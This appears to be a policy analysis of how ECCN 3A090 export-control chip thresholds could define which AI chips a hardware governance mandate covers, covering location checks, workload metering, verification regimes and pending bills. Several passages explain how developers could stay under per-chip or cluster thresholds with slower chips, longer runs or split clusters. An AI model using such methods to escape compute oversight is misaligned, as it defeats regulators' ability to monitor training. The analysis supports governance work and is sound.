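# Using Export-Control Chip Definitions to Decide Which Chips a Domestic or Worldwide Hardware Governance Mandate Covers

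## What a chip mandate is and how export controls define an AI chip

A hardware governance mandate is a legal duty to build, install or operate a safety, security or verification feature in a class of computer chips, wherever the chips are sold or used. The chips are the processors that train and run artificial-intelligence models, mostly in large data centers. U.S. export-control regulations already describe such processors in detail, under the code 3A090. The Commerce Department wrote that description to decide which chips need government permission before they go abroad. A mandate would also apply it to chips that never leave the country.

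A statute requiring every "AI chip" to carry a feature that confirms its location would need to define the term, because gaming graphics cards and phone processors can also run AI models. Manufacturers need a test they can apply to their own products, and an inspector or a court needs to be able to repeat it and get the same answer. The export entry appeals to drafters because it provides such a test in the form of a calculation, and some bills in Congress already borrow it.

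### The features a mandate might require

Engineers and policy researchers call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are functions in a chip, its firmware or its supporting software that let someone verify or limit where or how the chip is used. Location verification gives evidence of where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to servers at known places, since a fast enough reply cannot have come from far away. Offline licensing ties a chip's operation to a signed digital permit that expires and that an operator can replace without connecting the chip to a network. Workload reporting records or estimates what kind of computing a chip is doing, so that a regulator could learn of a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates how close each is to working.

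Software that analyzes power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Counting operations on the chip is further off. Nvidia's H100 processor already contains performance counters, but the company designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip mechanisms, then four more years to deploy them widely. A requirement implemented through firmware could cover chips already in use, but a requirement to add new circuitry has to apply to designers years before sale, when they will be applying the legal test to products that don't exist yet.

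### The control list and who applies it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls on commercial goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. It issues its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Part 774 of the EAR contains the Commerce Control List, a catalog of commodities, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In the ECCN 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods.

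Companies normally classify their own products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 774* includes an "Order of Review" that sets out the sequence for working through the list, and the company compares its product's properties with the text of each candidate entry. If the answer is unclear, the company can file a classification request through the Bureau's online system. A product that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99. A chip can therefore be classified without any official reviewing it. This is convenient for a mandate covering thousands of products, but it is a drawback for anyone who doubts the manufacturer's numbers.

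A foundry, or contract manufacturer, makes chips that other companies designed, and it may not know how fast the finished product will run. For foundries and for firms that package and test chips, the EAR therefore presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. An attestation of the chip's performance from an approved or authorized designer can rebut this presumption. So can an attestation from the foundry or an approved packaging firm that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these routes for some designers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EAR use transistor count as a proxy for speed because a foundry can estimate the count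 from the manufacturing process and the size of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A domestic regulator inspecting a factory would have much the same difficulty knowing how fast the finished chips will run.

### How the entry measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the full text of 3A090. Paragraphs .a and .b cover processors, and .c covers memory. A note to the processor paragraphs lists graphics processors, tensor processors, vision processors, programmable logic and custom-built chips, among others. The list is not exhaustive and coverage depends on two quantities, so a manufacturer gains nothing by calling its product something new.

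Total processing performance, or TPP, measures speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist mostly of this step repeated. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The trillions of operations per second listed on a datasheet therefore usually already equal 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied, or of the larger one if their sizes differ.

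Multiplying by bit length puts chips designed for different bit lengths on one scale. A processor that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts. If it has several processing units, their scores are added together. Some processors can skip the zeros in a "sparse" matrix and so advertise a higher speed, but the entry requires the TPP calculation to use the speed for dense matrices.

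The other quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that modern manufacturing processes use instead of flat ones. Dies with the older flat transistors don't count, so a designer cannot lower a fast chip's performance density by packaging it with a large, cheap die of that older type.

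### The thresholds

The processor paragraphs combine the two quantities in four alternative tests.

| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in paragraph .a, whatever its size, and a chip below 1,600 belongs in neither processor paragraph. Between those scores, classification also depends on density. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimeter die has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in paragraph .a. If the same performance is spread over 500 square millimeters, the density falls to 4 and the chip moves to paragraph .b. At 800 square millimeters the density is 2.5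 and neither paragraph covers the chip, though it computes just as fast. The rule considers density because a buyer can wire together many small, efficient chips to do the work of a large one, and a test of speed per chip would miss them. 3A090 therefore isn't a simple ranking by power, and a drafter who describes it as "chips above 4,800" leaves out three of its four tests.

The text of .b.2 sets no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 meets both .a.1 and .b.2. Exporters can treat it as a paragraph .a chip. But a statute that copied only paragraph .b to cover mid-range chips would also cover some very fast ones.

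A note excludes from both processor paragraphs any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centers. The entry therefore covers gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more but no gaming card below that, whatever its performance density.

Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its package. BIS added this paragraph in December 2024 in an interim final rule (Federal Register, 2024). The paragraph excludes memory packaged with a processor if processing is the combined product's dominant function. A mandate that applied to "items in 3A090", without naming paragraphs, would therefore require makers of standalone memory stacks to install workload reporting on them, even though the stacks don't run workloads.

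Chips are mostly shipped inside larger products, and the control list also covers products that contain controlled chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), another law-firm guide, describes ECCN 4A090 as covering computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs. These paragraphs cover products that belong elsewhere on the list, such as encryption equipment, but contain a chip with 3A090-level performance.

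The same 2023 rule gave the processor paragraphs their present .a and .b structure, partly in response to complaints. One commenter had told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version, and that smaller firms would either break the rules unknowingly or restrict legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it did simplify the calculations. The complaint is relevant to a domestic mandate, which would bring in companies that have never exported anything and have no EAR specialists on staff.

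### One chip worked through

Nvidia's H200 is a data-center processor that performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense matrices. Since that figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, the underlying rate is 494.75 MacTOPS, and the formula gives:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The chip runs 8-bit operations at about 1,979 trillion per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Multiplying that speed by 8 bits gives 15,832 again, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves. Using the speed advertised for sparse matrices, which is commonly double the dense speed, would wrongly give 31,664.

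The H200's total processing performance of 15,832 is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold in test .a.1, which is enough to place it in 3A090.a. It also meets test .a.2, because its processor die measures about 814 square millimeters, giving a performance density of roughly 19.4, more than three times the 5.92 threshold. Its density would fall below 5.92 only if it had more than 2,674 square millimeters of applicable silicon, and it would still meet test .a.1. No plausible disagreement over measurements would therefore take the H200 out of 3A090.a.

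### Classification, license requirement and review policy

Classification depends only on what the product is. An H200 that a California distributor sells to a Texas data center falls under 3A090.a, just like one being shipped to Shanghai, even though the Texas sale is not an export and needs no export license.

A separate rule, the license requirement, determines whether a product with a given classification needs permission to go to a particular destination or user. For advanced chips, the main text is section 742.6(a)(6) of the EAR. It refers to countries by lettered groups, such as D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In the version current in June 2026, as given in *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, paragraph .a chips needed a license to every destination. Paragraph .b chips needed one only to groups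 D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in either of two groups of favored partners. Memory under paragraph .c needed one only to Macau and group D:5. License exceptions can lift a requirement for particular transactions.

When a company needs a license, BIS judges the application under a license review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal, while case-by-case review means that officials weigh the particular transaction. These policies are in a different part of the same section, 742.6(b)(10).

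In January 2026, the United States changed how it reviewed license applications to export the H200 to China, but it did not change the chip's classification or remove the license requirement. At the start of the year, these applications faced a presumption of denial. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule named the H200 as an example. Applicants had to certify, among other things, that the exports would not delay orders for US customers and that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the company had shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory also had to test the chips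 before export. The rule amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the EAR but not part 774, which contains the control list, so the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, remained in 3A090.a.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the worldwide license requirement for paragraph .a chips, which was left over from a January 2025 rule that the agency had never enforced. The new rule required a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. Morrison Foerster note that it also restored the older requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. An ordinary sale of H200s to a French company in France no longer needed the license that had been required on paper since early 2025. The rule did amend part 774, but the law firm's list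 of changes includes none to the speed or density thresholds, and the H200 remained a 3A090.a chip.

Both rules put TPP to new uses, so a drafter searching the EAR for an AI-chip threshold could easily pick the wrong number. The 4,800 in 3A090 is used to define a class of chips. The 21,000 in the January rule is used to decide which license applications get a less restrictive review, and it is a ceiling, so it excludes the most powerful chips. The 12,000,000 in the November rule is a total TPP across many chips. A data center falls under a new license requirement if it gives companies headquartered in group D:5 or Macau access to more than that total, which is equivalent to about 758 H200s.

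The separation is less clean in the regulatory text, because an ECCN entry includes a table of license requirements above the list of items it covers. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised ECCN 3A090 to fix a mistake in that table. The faulty row had applied the regional-stability control to "the entire entry, except 3A090.a", and the corrected one applied it to 3A090.a. Anyone watching for amendments to the entry would have seen one take effect, even though it didn't change which chips the entry covers.

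## Stating what the mandate is for before choosing its chips

BIS wrote 3A090 to keep certain processors away from China's military and security services, and it set the thresholds by weighing that aim against the interests of US exporters. Drafters who copy the thresholds also adopt that compromise. Whether it suits a governance mandate depends on the mandate's purpose, which might be to catch smuggled chips, meter large training runs, verify an international limit on training, or keep the option of locating or halting computing later.

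### What BIS wrote 3A090 to do

The entry dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In the preamble, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. The new regional-stability license requirement applied only to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS objected to particular users and uses, and did not object to the same processor being used in the United States.

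The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled chips by performance partly because it could not reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones. In its 2023 revision, BIS explained that China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which joins civilian research to military programs, had made purely civil sales much harder to identify. BIS therefore uses chip performance as a substitute for knowing the customer. A domestic regulator needs that substitute less because it can require a data center's operator to identify itself and describe its work.

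The controls were also meant to spare ordinary trade. BIS called its approach calibrated and wrote that it had tried not to undercut US technology leadership or interfere unduly with commerce. When commenters warned that foreign suppliers would fill the gap, the agency replied that it shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposes. It also acknowledged that the restrictions might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers. BIS still put security first, writing that worries about trade could not deter it from acting.

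### How that purpose shaped the thresholds

By 2023 BIS had learned that some chips outside its original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it controlled. It widened the entry and sorted chips into tiers. Paragraph .a covered the most powerful data-center chips, and paragraph .b covered weaker ones that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters could send paragraph .b chips to China under a new license exception if they notified BIS first and officials raised no objection within 25 days, so the lower tier served more to monitor these exports than to ban them.

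The performance-density test, which BIS added in the same revision, does not cover low-density chips, however many a customer buys. Building a cluster from them takes more silicon for the same speed, and probably more power and money. An agency trying to slow a rival can count that extra expense as a partial success. But the expense does not help a regulator account for large training runs, because those runs can still take place on chips without meters.

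BIS excluded consumer products for commercial reasons, because it did not want the wider thresholds to catch more and more ordinary chips over time. Consumer chips too fast for the exclusion stayed in paragraph .a, but the license exception let exporters send them to China after giving notice. Two chips with identical speed and density can therefore get different treatment because their makers intended them for different markets. That distinction is reasonable for an export rule meant to spare gaming sales, but the intended market reveals little about what either chip can compute.

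BIS also asked industry for hardware limits that would exempt an AI chip from 3A090. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI processors, with data transfer to or from the outside world capped at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Such a product could handle small and medium training jobs but could not join a large cluster, so BIS would have less reason to deny it to anyone. If a mandate covered "chips in 3A090", the product would fall outside the mandate because it carried a safety feature, and its maker would then no longer be required to keep that feature or add any other.

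### Which chips each purpose needs

| Purpose | Chips that matter | Chips already sold | Unit for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching smuggled chips | Chips that restricted buyers cannot lawfully get | Matter if they are abroad or could be diverted | Single chip |
| Metering large training runs | Any chips that work together at sufficient scale | Matter, since they can train models too | Cluster or training run |
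| Verifying an international limit | The same, from any maker and in every country concerned | Matter greatly, since hidden stock can defeat the limit | Cluster, plus the total left untracked |
| Keeping the option to locate or halt computing | Any chip that may become important during its working life | Matter, mainly through records | Single chip, with a low threshold |

### Catching smuggled chips

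Borrowing the export-control definition fits best when the mandate is meant to catch smuggling. A smuggled chip is one that somebody moved without the license it needed, so BIS's list largely determines which chips can be smuggled. Buyers in China can usually get unlisted chips openly, so a location check on those chips would have no smuggling to detect. When BIS adds a chip to the list, smugglers gain a reason to carry it and the check becomes useful. A drafter who wrote a new definition for this purpose would reproduce most of 3A090.

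The problem is large enough to justify some such feature. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, because investigators know only about the diversion they have detected. Designers often sell through server makers, distributors and resellers, and each transaction gives smugglers an opportunity. Kondi (2026) traced likely routes in *Covert Compute*, including acquisitions by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

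Bills in Congress already borrow export-control definitions. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025 and published on GovInfo, defines its covered products by ECCN, including 3A090. A later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lists 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related entries, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centers, central processing units, and chips that mainly route network traffic. It also exempts every covered product in the United States. These exclusions show where the amendment's purpose differs from that of export controls. For example, BIS kept very fast gaming chips in 3A090, but the amendment excludes them.

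In November 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, as reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, though its own tracking tool covers 100,000 processors, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article reports CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which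 country a chip is in, which is the first thing an export investigator needs to know.

Software can perform such a check, so it can be added to chips already sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that software that times a chip's replies is feasible and relatively cheap. CSET's researchers compared this method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, though the researchers still recommended inspections as a supplement.

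A location check cannot identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. BIS raised a similar problem in 2023, when it cited reports of Chinese companies using data centers abroad. This is a sound objection to treating location checks as a complete export-control policy, but a weaker one to using them to find missing chips.

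The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that defends the bill, says the software would reveal nothing about the models a chip is training or the data it is processing. This addresses a privacy concern, but it also means that the anti-smuggling feature cannot be used to measure a chip's workloads.

### Metering large training runs

Suppose a regulator wants to know about every training run of 10^26 operations or more. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that line to 10^26. A single H200 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 8,000 years to finish such a run. No individual chip is a concern on this measure. What matters is how many chips work together, and for how long:

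Chips needed = total operations ÷ (seconds × utilization × peak operations per second per chip)

Utilization is the share of theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilization, using 16-bit operations:

H200: 10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 32,500 chips

Slower chip: 10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4 × 148 × 10^12) ≈ 217,000 chips

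The slower chip has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold in paragraph .b. If its applicable die area exceeds 740 square millimeters, its performance density falls below 3.2 and it meets none of the entry's four tests. A developer with 217,000 of these chips could complete the run without any chip that a 3A090-based mandate covers. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 53,600.

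The calculation shows that a per-chip threshold cannot guarantee that every large run gets metered, but not that anyone is training this way or that it would be practical. Both lines assume 40% utilization, but a cluster with nearly seven times as many chips has more data to move between them and more parts to fail, so it would probably need even more of the slower chips. Memory and power could also rule the project out, and 217,000 chips would draw enough electricity to be hard to hide. A US company that can lawfully buy H200s would have little reason to try unless the slower chips were very cheap or it strongly wanted to avoid metering.

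Still, the single chip is the wrong unit for this purpose, and BIS uses larger units when it regulates total computing power. Its 2022 rule defined a "supercomputer" as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. In 2023 the agency told a commenter that 3A090 measures a single chip, while the older computer entry 4A003 measures combined performance. Ansari notes that export controls provide no way to detect buyers who combine weaker chips.

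A cluster threshold can miss a large training run if the developer uses fewer chips for longer. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters with fast networking. That equals about 101,000 H200s at 16-bit speed, enough to finish 10^26 operations in about a month. The 32,500 H200s in the example fall well below it. A drafter who sets a cluster threshold is therefore also choosing how slowly a developer must train to stay under it. Developers can also split a run among several cloud providers, and Ansari reports that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when they do.

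A mandate could still use 3A090 to decide which new chips carry a meter, and use a separate cluster rule to decide who must report. Existing chips would depend on the cluster rule for years. That is workable, at least with honest providers, because cloud companies already record chip types and hours of use for billing.

### Verifying an international limit

If governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would have to convince its rivals that no larger run was secretly under way. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) describes a regime in which states move every AI cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. If developers learned to train dangerous models across many small sites, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted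 size.

There is a fair case for starting from 3A090 even here, because most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. A list of powerful data-center chips would therefore probably account for most AI computing immediately. But a limit can still fail because, as Barnett argues, a large enough number of untracked chips can support a forbidden run even if they are a small share of the total. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are about twice the 217,000 slow chips in the example. They aren't all in one place, and nobody knows exactly what they are, but a verifier would have to account for them.

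Better algorithms also shrink the amount of hardware that matters. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year later, a developer could match the example's result with about 72,000 of the slower chips at the low estimate, or about 3,600 at the high one. The range is too wide to plan around, but at either end regulators would need to lower a cluster limit regularly.

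### Keeping the option to locate or halt computing

Some advocates want no limit today but want governments to be able to impose one later. Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point at which restraint becomes impossible. Once chips are spread among many owners, finding them may be impractical. Barnett therefore recommends that new AI chips have always-on, tamper-resistant location features, so that a chip must prove where it is to work. A feature that an operator could switch off would not rule out use in an unauthorized place.

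This purpose does call for a per-chip threshold, but it should account for the chip's whole working life. A processor that is unimportant when sold may matter five years later, when developers need fewer operations to train the same model. That suggests a threshold below 3A090's, though it can't be lowered indefinitely. If a single consumer graphics card could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett expects governance through computing hardware to become infeasible anyway.

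Whether a list of chips serves this purpose depends on the rest of the statute. Huizenga's amendment would not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, limits on where a chip can operate, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Those omissions suit a bill about smuggling, but they leave a government with little ability to halt anything.

Governments can't add circuits to chips already in use, but they can find out who has them. Barnett recommends that states identify stockpiles at home and abroad, and that developers report their hardware. IAPS proposes combining location checks with a central chip registry. Huizenga would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each covered product, and demand the necessary information from companies that design, sell or distribute products for export. That record would miss chips in the US.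 Smuggled chips will also be hard to register because they leave few formal records, as will chips at military sites that governments prefer not to disclose. Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than tracing chips after sale, which is a reason to start recording sales before the untraced stock grows. A registry can reasonably cover more products than a hardware requirement does, because it adds nothing to the chip.

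### What a wrong list costs

When an export-denial list is too narrow, restricted buyers get useful chips, as BIS found after its 2022 rule. When the list is too wide, US companies lose sales and foreign competitors gain customers. A feature mandate that covers too few chips instead leaves some large-scale computing unverified. If it covers too many, makers and buyers pay for features on products that pose no concern, and each of those products has a new component that an attacker might exploit.

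The number of people affected differs as well. BIS expected its 2023 changes to produce about 3,000 notifications and 200 license applications a year. A domestic mandate would apply to every covered unit, including those in universities and small companies that never trade abroad. The silicon may be the smaller expense, since Ansari describes a proposed design whose 10,000 small security blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area. The security risk depends more on what the feature can do. A flaw in a timing check might reveal roughly where a chip is, while a flaw in a remote off switch could let an attacker shut down a data center. Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to study lost performance and new vulnerabilities before strengthening the required mechanisms.

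Mistakes in coverage also last longer under some rules than others. BIS can amend its list and stop the next shipment, although it can't recall chips already shipped. A regulator can sometimes correct a firmware requirement on chips already in use. But if a hardware mandate misses a chip, that chip will run for years without the feature, and a chip built with unnecessary circuits will keep them. Wide coverage therefore makes sense for records and simple software checks, but features that can disable a chip are better reserved for products dangerous enough to justify the risk.

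Copying 3A090 for a metering mandate would miss relevant chips and include irrelevant ones. It would leave out the 2,368-TPP chip on a large die, which could matter a great deal in a cluster of 217,000. It would include a gaming card with a TPP of 5,000, which 3A090 covers because a shipment of such cards could be useful to a restricted buyer. A single card in a home computer will never train a frontier model, and a workload meter on it would add cost and expose its owner's activity without giving the regulator useful information.

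## Choosing which part of the export-control text to borrow

Drafters have good reasons to start from 3A090 even where its thresholds suit anti-smuggling rules better than metering. BIS has already written the formulas, heard complaints about them and seen how manufacturers responded. But a mandate can use the export-control definition by naming the code, naming the code along with similar products, copying its numerical thresholds, or relying on whether a sale needed a license. These approaches cover different sets of chips, and bills in Congress contain examples of each.

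### Why drafters borrow, and how much of the benefit survives at home

Exporters have to know a chip's ECCN before they ship it, so Nvidia already has the staff to determine that the H200 is a 3A090.a chip. Much of this work is done even for chips with only American customers. For example, a California designer that sends its design files to a foundry in Taiwan is exporting technology, and the treatment of that technology depends partly on the chip it describes. Companies that design, make and use a chip entirely inside the United States may have no classification on file. They also have less reason to get it right. An exporter that picks the wrong code risks losing a shipment and paying penalties under ECRA, while a domestic seller that makes the same mistake has broken no export rule. A mandate can reuse the classification method, but it has to create its own duty to classify and its own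 penalty for false classifications.

The official technical notes carry over better because their measurements don't depend on where a chip is sold. The weak point is the exclusion for chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers. A maker could avoid an expensive mandated feature by selling such a chip as a workstation part, and some customers would put it in a data center anyway. Exporters can try this too, but under a domestic mandate makers would have that incentive on every sale.

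Borrowing also gives a mandate an agency that already understands the subject. BIS answers classification requests, and its staff have spent years arguing with chip companies about these measurements. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the annual defense bill borrows more than the definition. It treats a violation of its chip-security rules as a violation of ECRA, and it applies the ECRA section that exempts export rules from most of the ordinary requirements for federal rulemaking and court review. BIS knows less about domestic computing. It licenses shipments and investigates diversion, but it has no routine program for inspecting American data centers that have never bought or sold anything abroad. Its staff could classify a chip, but their expertise probably wouldn't tell them whether a meter inside it is working.

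The last reason is that a statute referring to 3A090 can incorporate BIS's later fixes. When BIS widened the entry in 2023, any law that referred to its current text would have covered the additional chips without a new vote. This only works when BIS fixes the text the law borrowed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the interim final rule of November 2026 was the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The rule dealt with foreign companies' remote use of chips and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, so a mandate that had borrowed the entry would have gained nothing from it.

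BIS might not close domestic loopholes. If a designer released a slightly slower chip so that American customers could avoid a workload meter, BIS would have no export-control reason to respond unless the chip was also useful to a restricted buyer abroad. BIS might even prefer to leave the threshold alone to protect foreign sales.

### Naming the code

The shortest method is to cite the ECCN. The *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, covers "an integrated circuit classified under Export Control Classification Number 3A090 or 3A001.z". It also covers computers and other products under 4A090 or 4A003.z. Citing these numbers brings in both formulas, all the thresholds and the technical notes, which would otherwise take several pages of statute.

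References to a whole entry also cover items the sponsors may not have wanted. The bill doesn't name a paragraph of 3A090, so on its face it includes the high-bandwidth memory in paragraph .c. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered product to have a location verification mechanism before it went abroad, but a stack of memory chips has no processor to answer a timing server. Officials could probably find a sensible reading, since the bill asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", but naming "3A090.a and 3A090.b" would have avoided the problem.

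The Senate bill's list of related codes is too short, because it includes only two of the nine ".z" paragraphs for products that contain 3A090-level chips. A server classified under 5A002.z because of its encryption functions could contain the same processors as a server in 4A090, but the bill's main list would not cover it.

A catch-all clause may cover such products by extending the law to items under an ECCN that is "a successor or substantially similar" to those listed. The product's own code still has to resemble a listed one. The clause therefore keeps chips covered if BIS renumbers 3A090, but it does much less about a chip that falls just outside the entry, because that chip has either an unrelated ECCN or the residual label EAR99, and neither is a successor to a listed code.

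The word "classified" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the company's own finding, a formal BIS answer, or the correct classification regardless of what anyone has found. The last reading makes the most sense, because a manufacturer shouldn't be able to escape a duty by failing to do the calculation. A domestic mandate should state explicitly that a product is covered if it meets the entry's criteria, whether or not anyone has classified it.

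### Adding similar products and taking others out

Huizenga's later amendment still starts with a list of codes, but the list includes 5A002.z, which closes the gap for encrypted servers. The amendment also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items," so it can apply to a chip that has none of the listed codes.

That is useful, because designers can aim just below a published threshold. But it weakens the main attraction of the export entry, which is that everyone can do the same calculation and get the same answer. The amendment gives no test for what counts as "substantially similar". The slow chip from the metering example, with a TPP of 2,368 on a large die, misses the 2,400 threshold by 1.3%. If it is substantially similar to a chip at 2,400, then 2,400 is not really the threshold, and the maker of a chip at 2,300 or 2,200 can't know where the real one is. If it isn't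 similar enough, it is hard to see what the phrase adds for processors.

An exporter can manage some of this vagueness by asking BIS before shipping. The vagueness is a bigger problem for a company deciding in 2027 which circuits to put in a chip for sale in 2030. The phrase would be a poor automatic test, but it might work in a hardware mandate that applied to a product only after an official had named it, given reasons and allowed time to redesign it.

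The amendment also tells the Secretary of Commerce to "routinely modify" the definition to ensure that the law covers only products designed or marketed for data centers. This is in effect an instruction to narrow the definition, rather than a broad power to keep up with technology. If developers were training large models on gaming cards, the Secretary could not use the instruction to cover those cards, and the separate exclusion for products outside the data-center market would still apply. The instruction also doesn't clearly authorize the Secretary to remove high-bandwidth memory, since most of it is made for data centers.

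The exclusions also have a small drafting fault. The amendment's duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product", but its list of exclusions modifies the term "covered integrated circuit", without "product". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same, since the exclusions would otherwise have no effect. But the exclusions for central processing units and network switches depend on that reading, and a company deciding whether to redesign a switch would want more certainty.

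Representative John Moolenaar's amendment to the same defense bill uses the codes for reporting rather than licensing. It would require the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence to publish measures of the AI hardware that China and other listed countries make and own. The amendment defines "AI hardware" as products under 3A090, 4A090 or a related .z code, including under a successor regulation, plus anything else the Secretary designates by regulation. It expressly gives no authority to change an export control.

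The products officials would have to count include chips designed by Chinese firms and made in China, whose makers have no reason to work out a US export code. Officials would have to estimate these chips' speed and die area from datasheets, testing or intelligence, and then apply the American criteria themselves. This is workable because both measures describe the physical product and don't depend on a US sale. But officials lose the convenience of existing company classifications when they apply a definition outside the market that BIS regulates.

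### Copying the numbers into the statute

A drafter can avoid some of the dependence on classification by writing the thresholds out. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, from Senators Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four others, would control exports of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. It covers products under 3A090 and 4A090 and products similar to them, but it also covers any chip that meets one of the following tests:

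| Test in the AI OVERWATCH Act | Relation to 3A090 |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Same as 3A090.a.1 |
| TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more | Merges parts of paragraphs .a and .b |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more | Merges parts of paragraphs .a and .b |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more | New |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more | New |
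| The two bandwidths together of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more | New |

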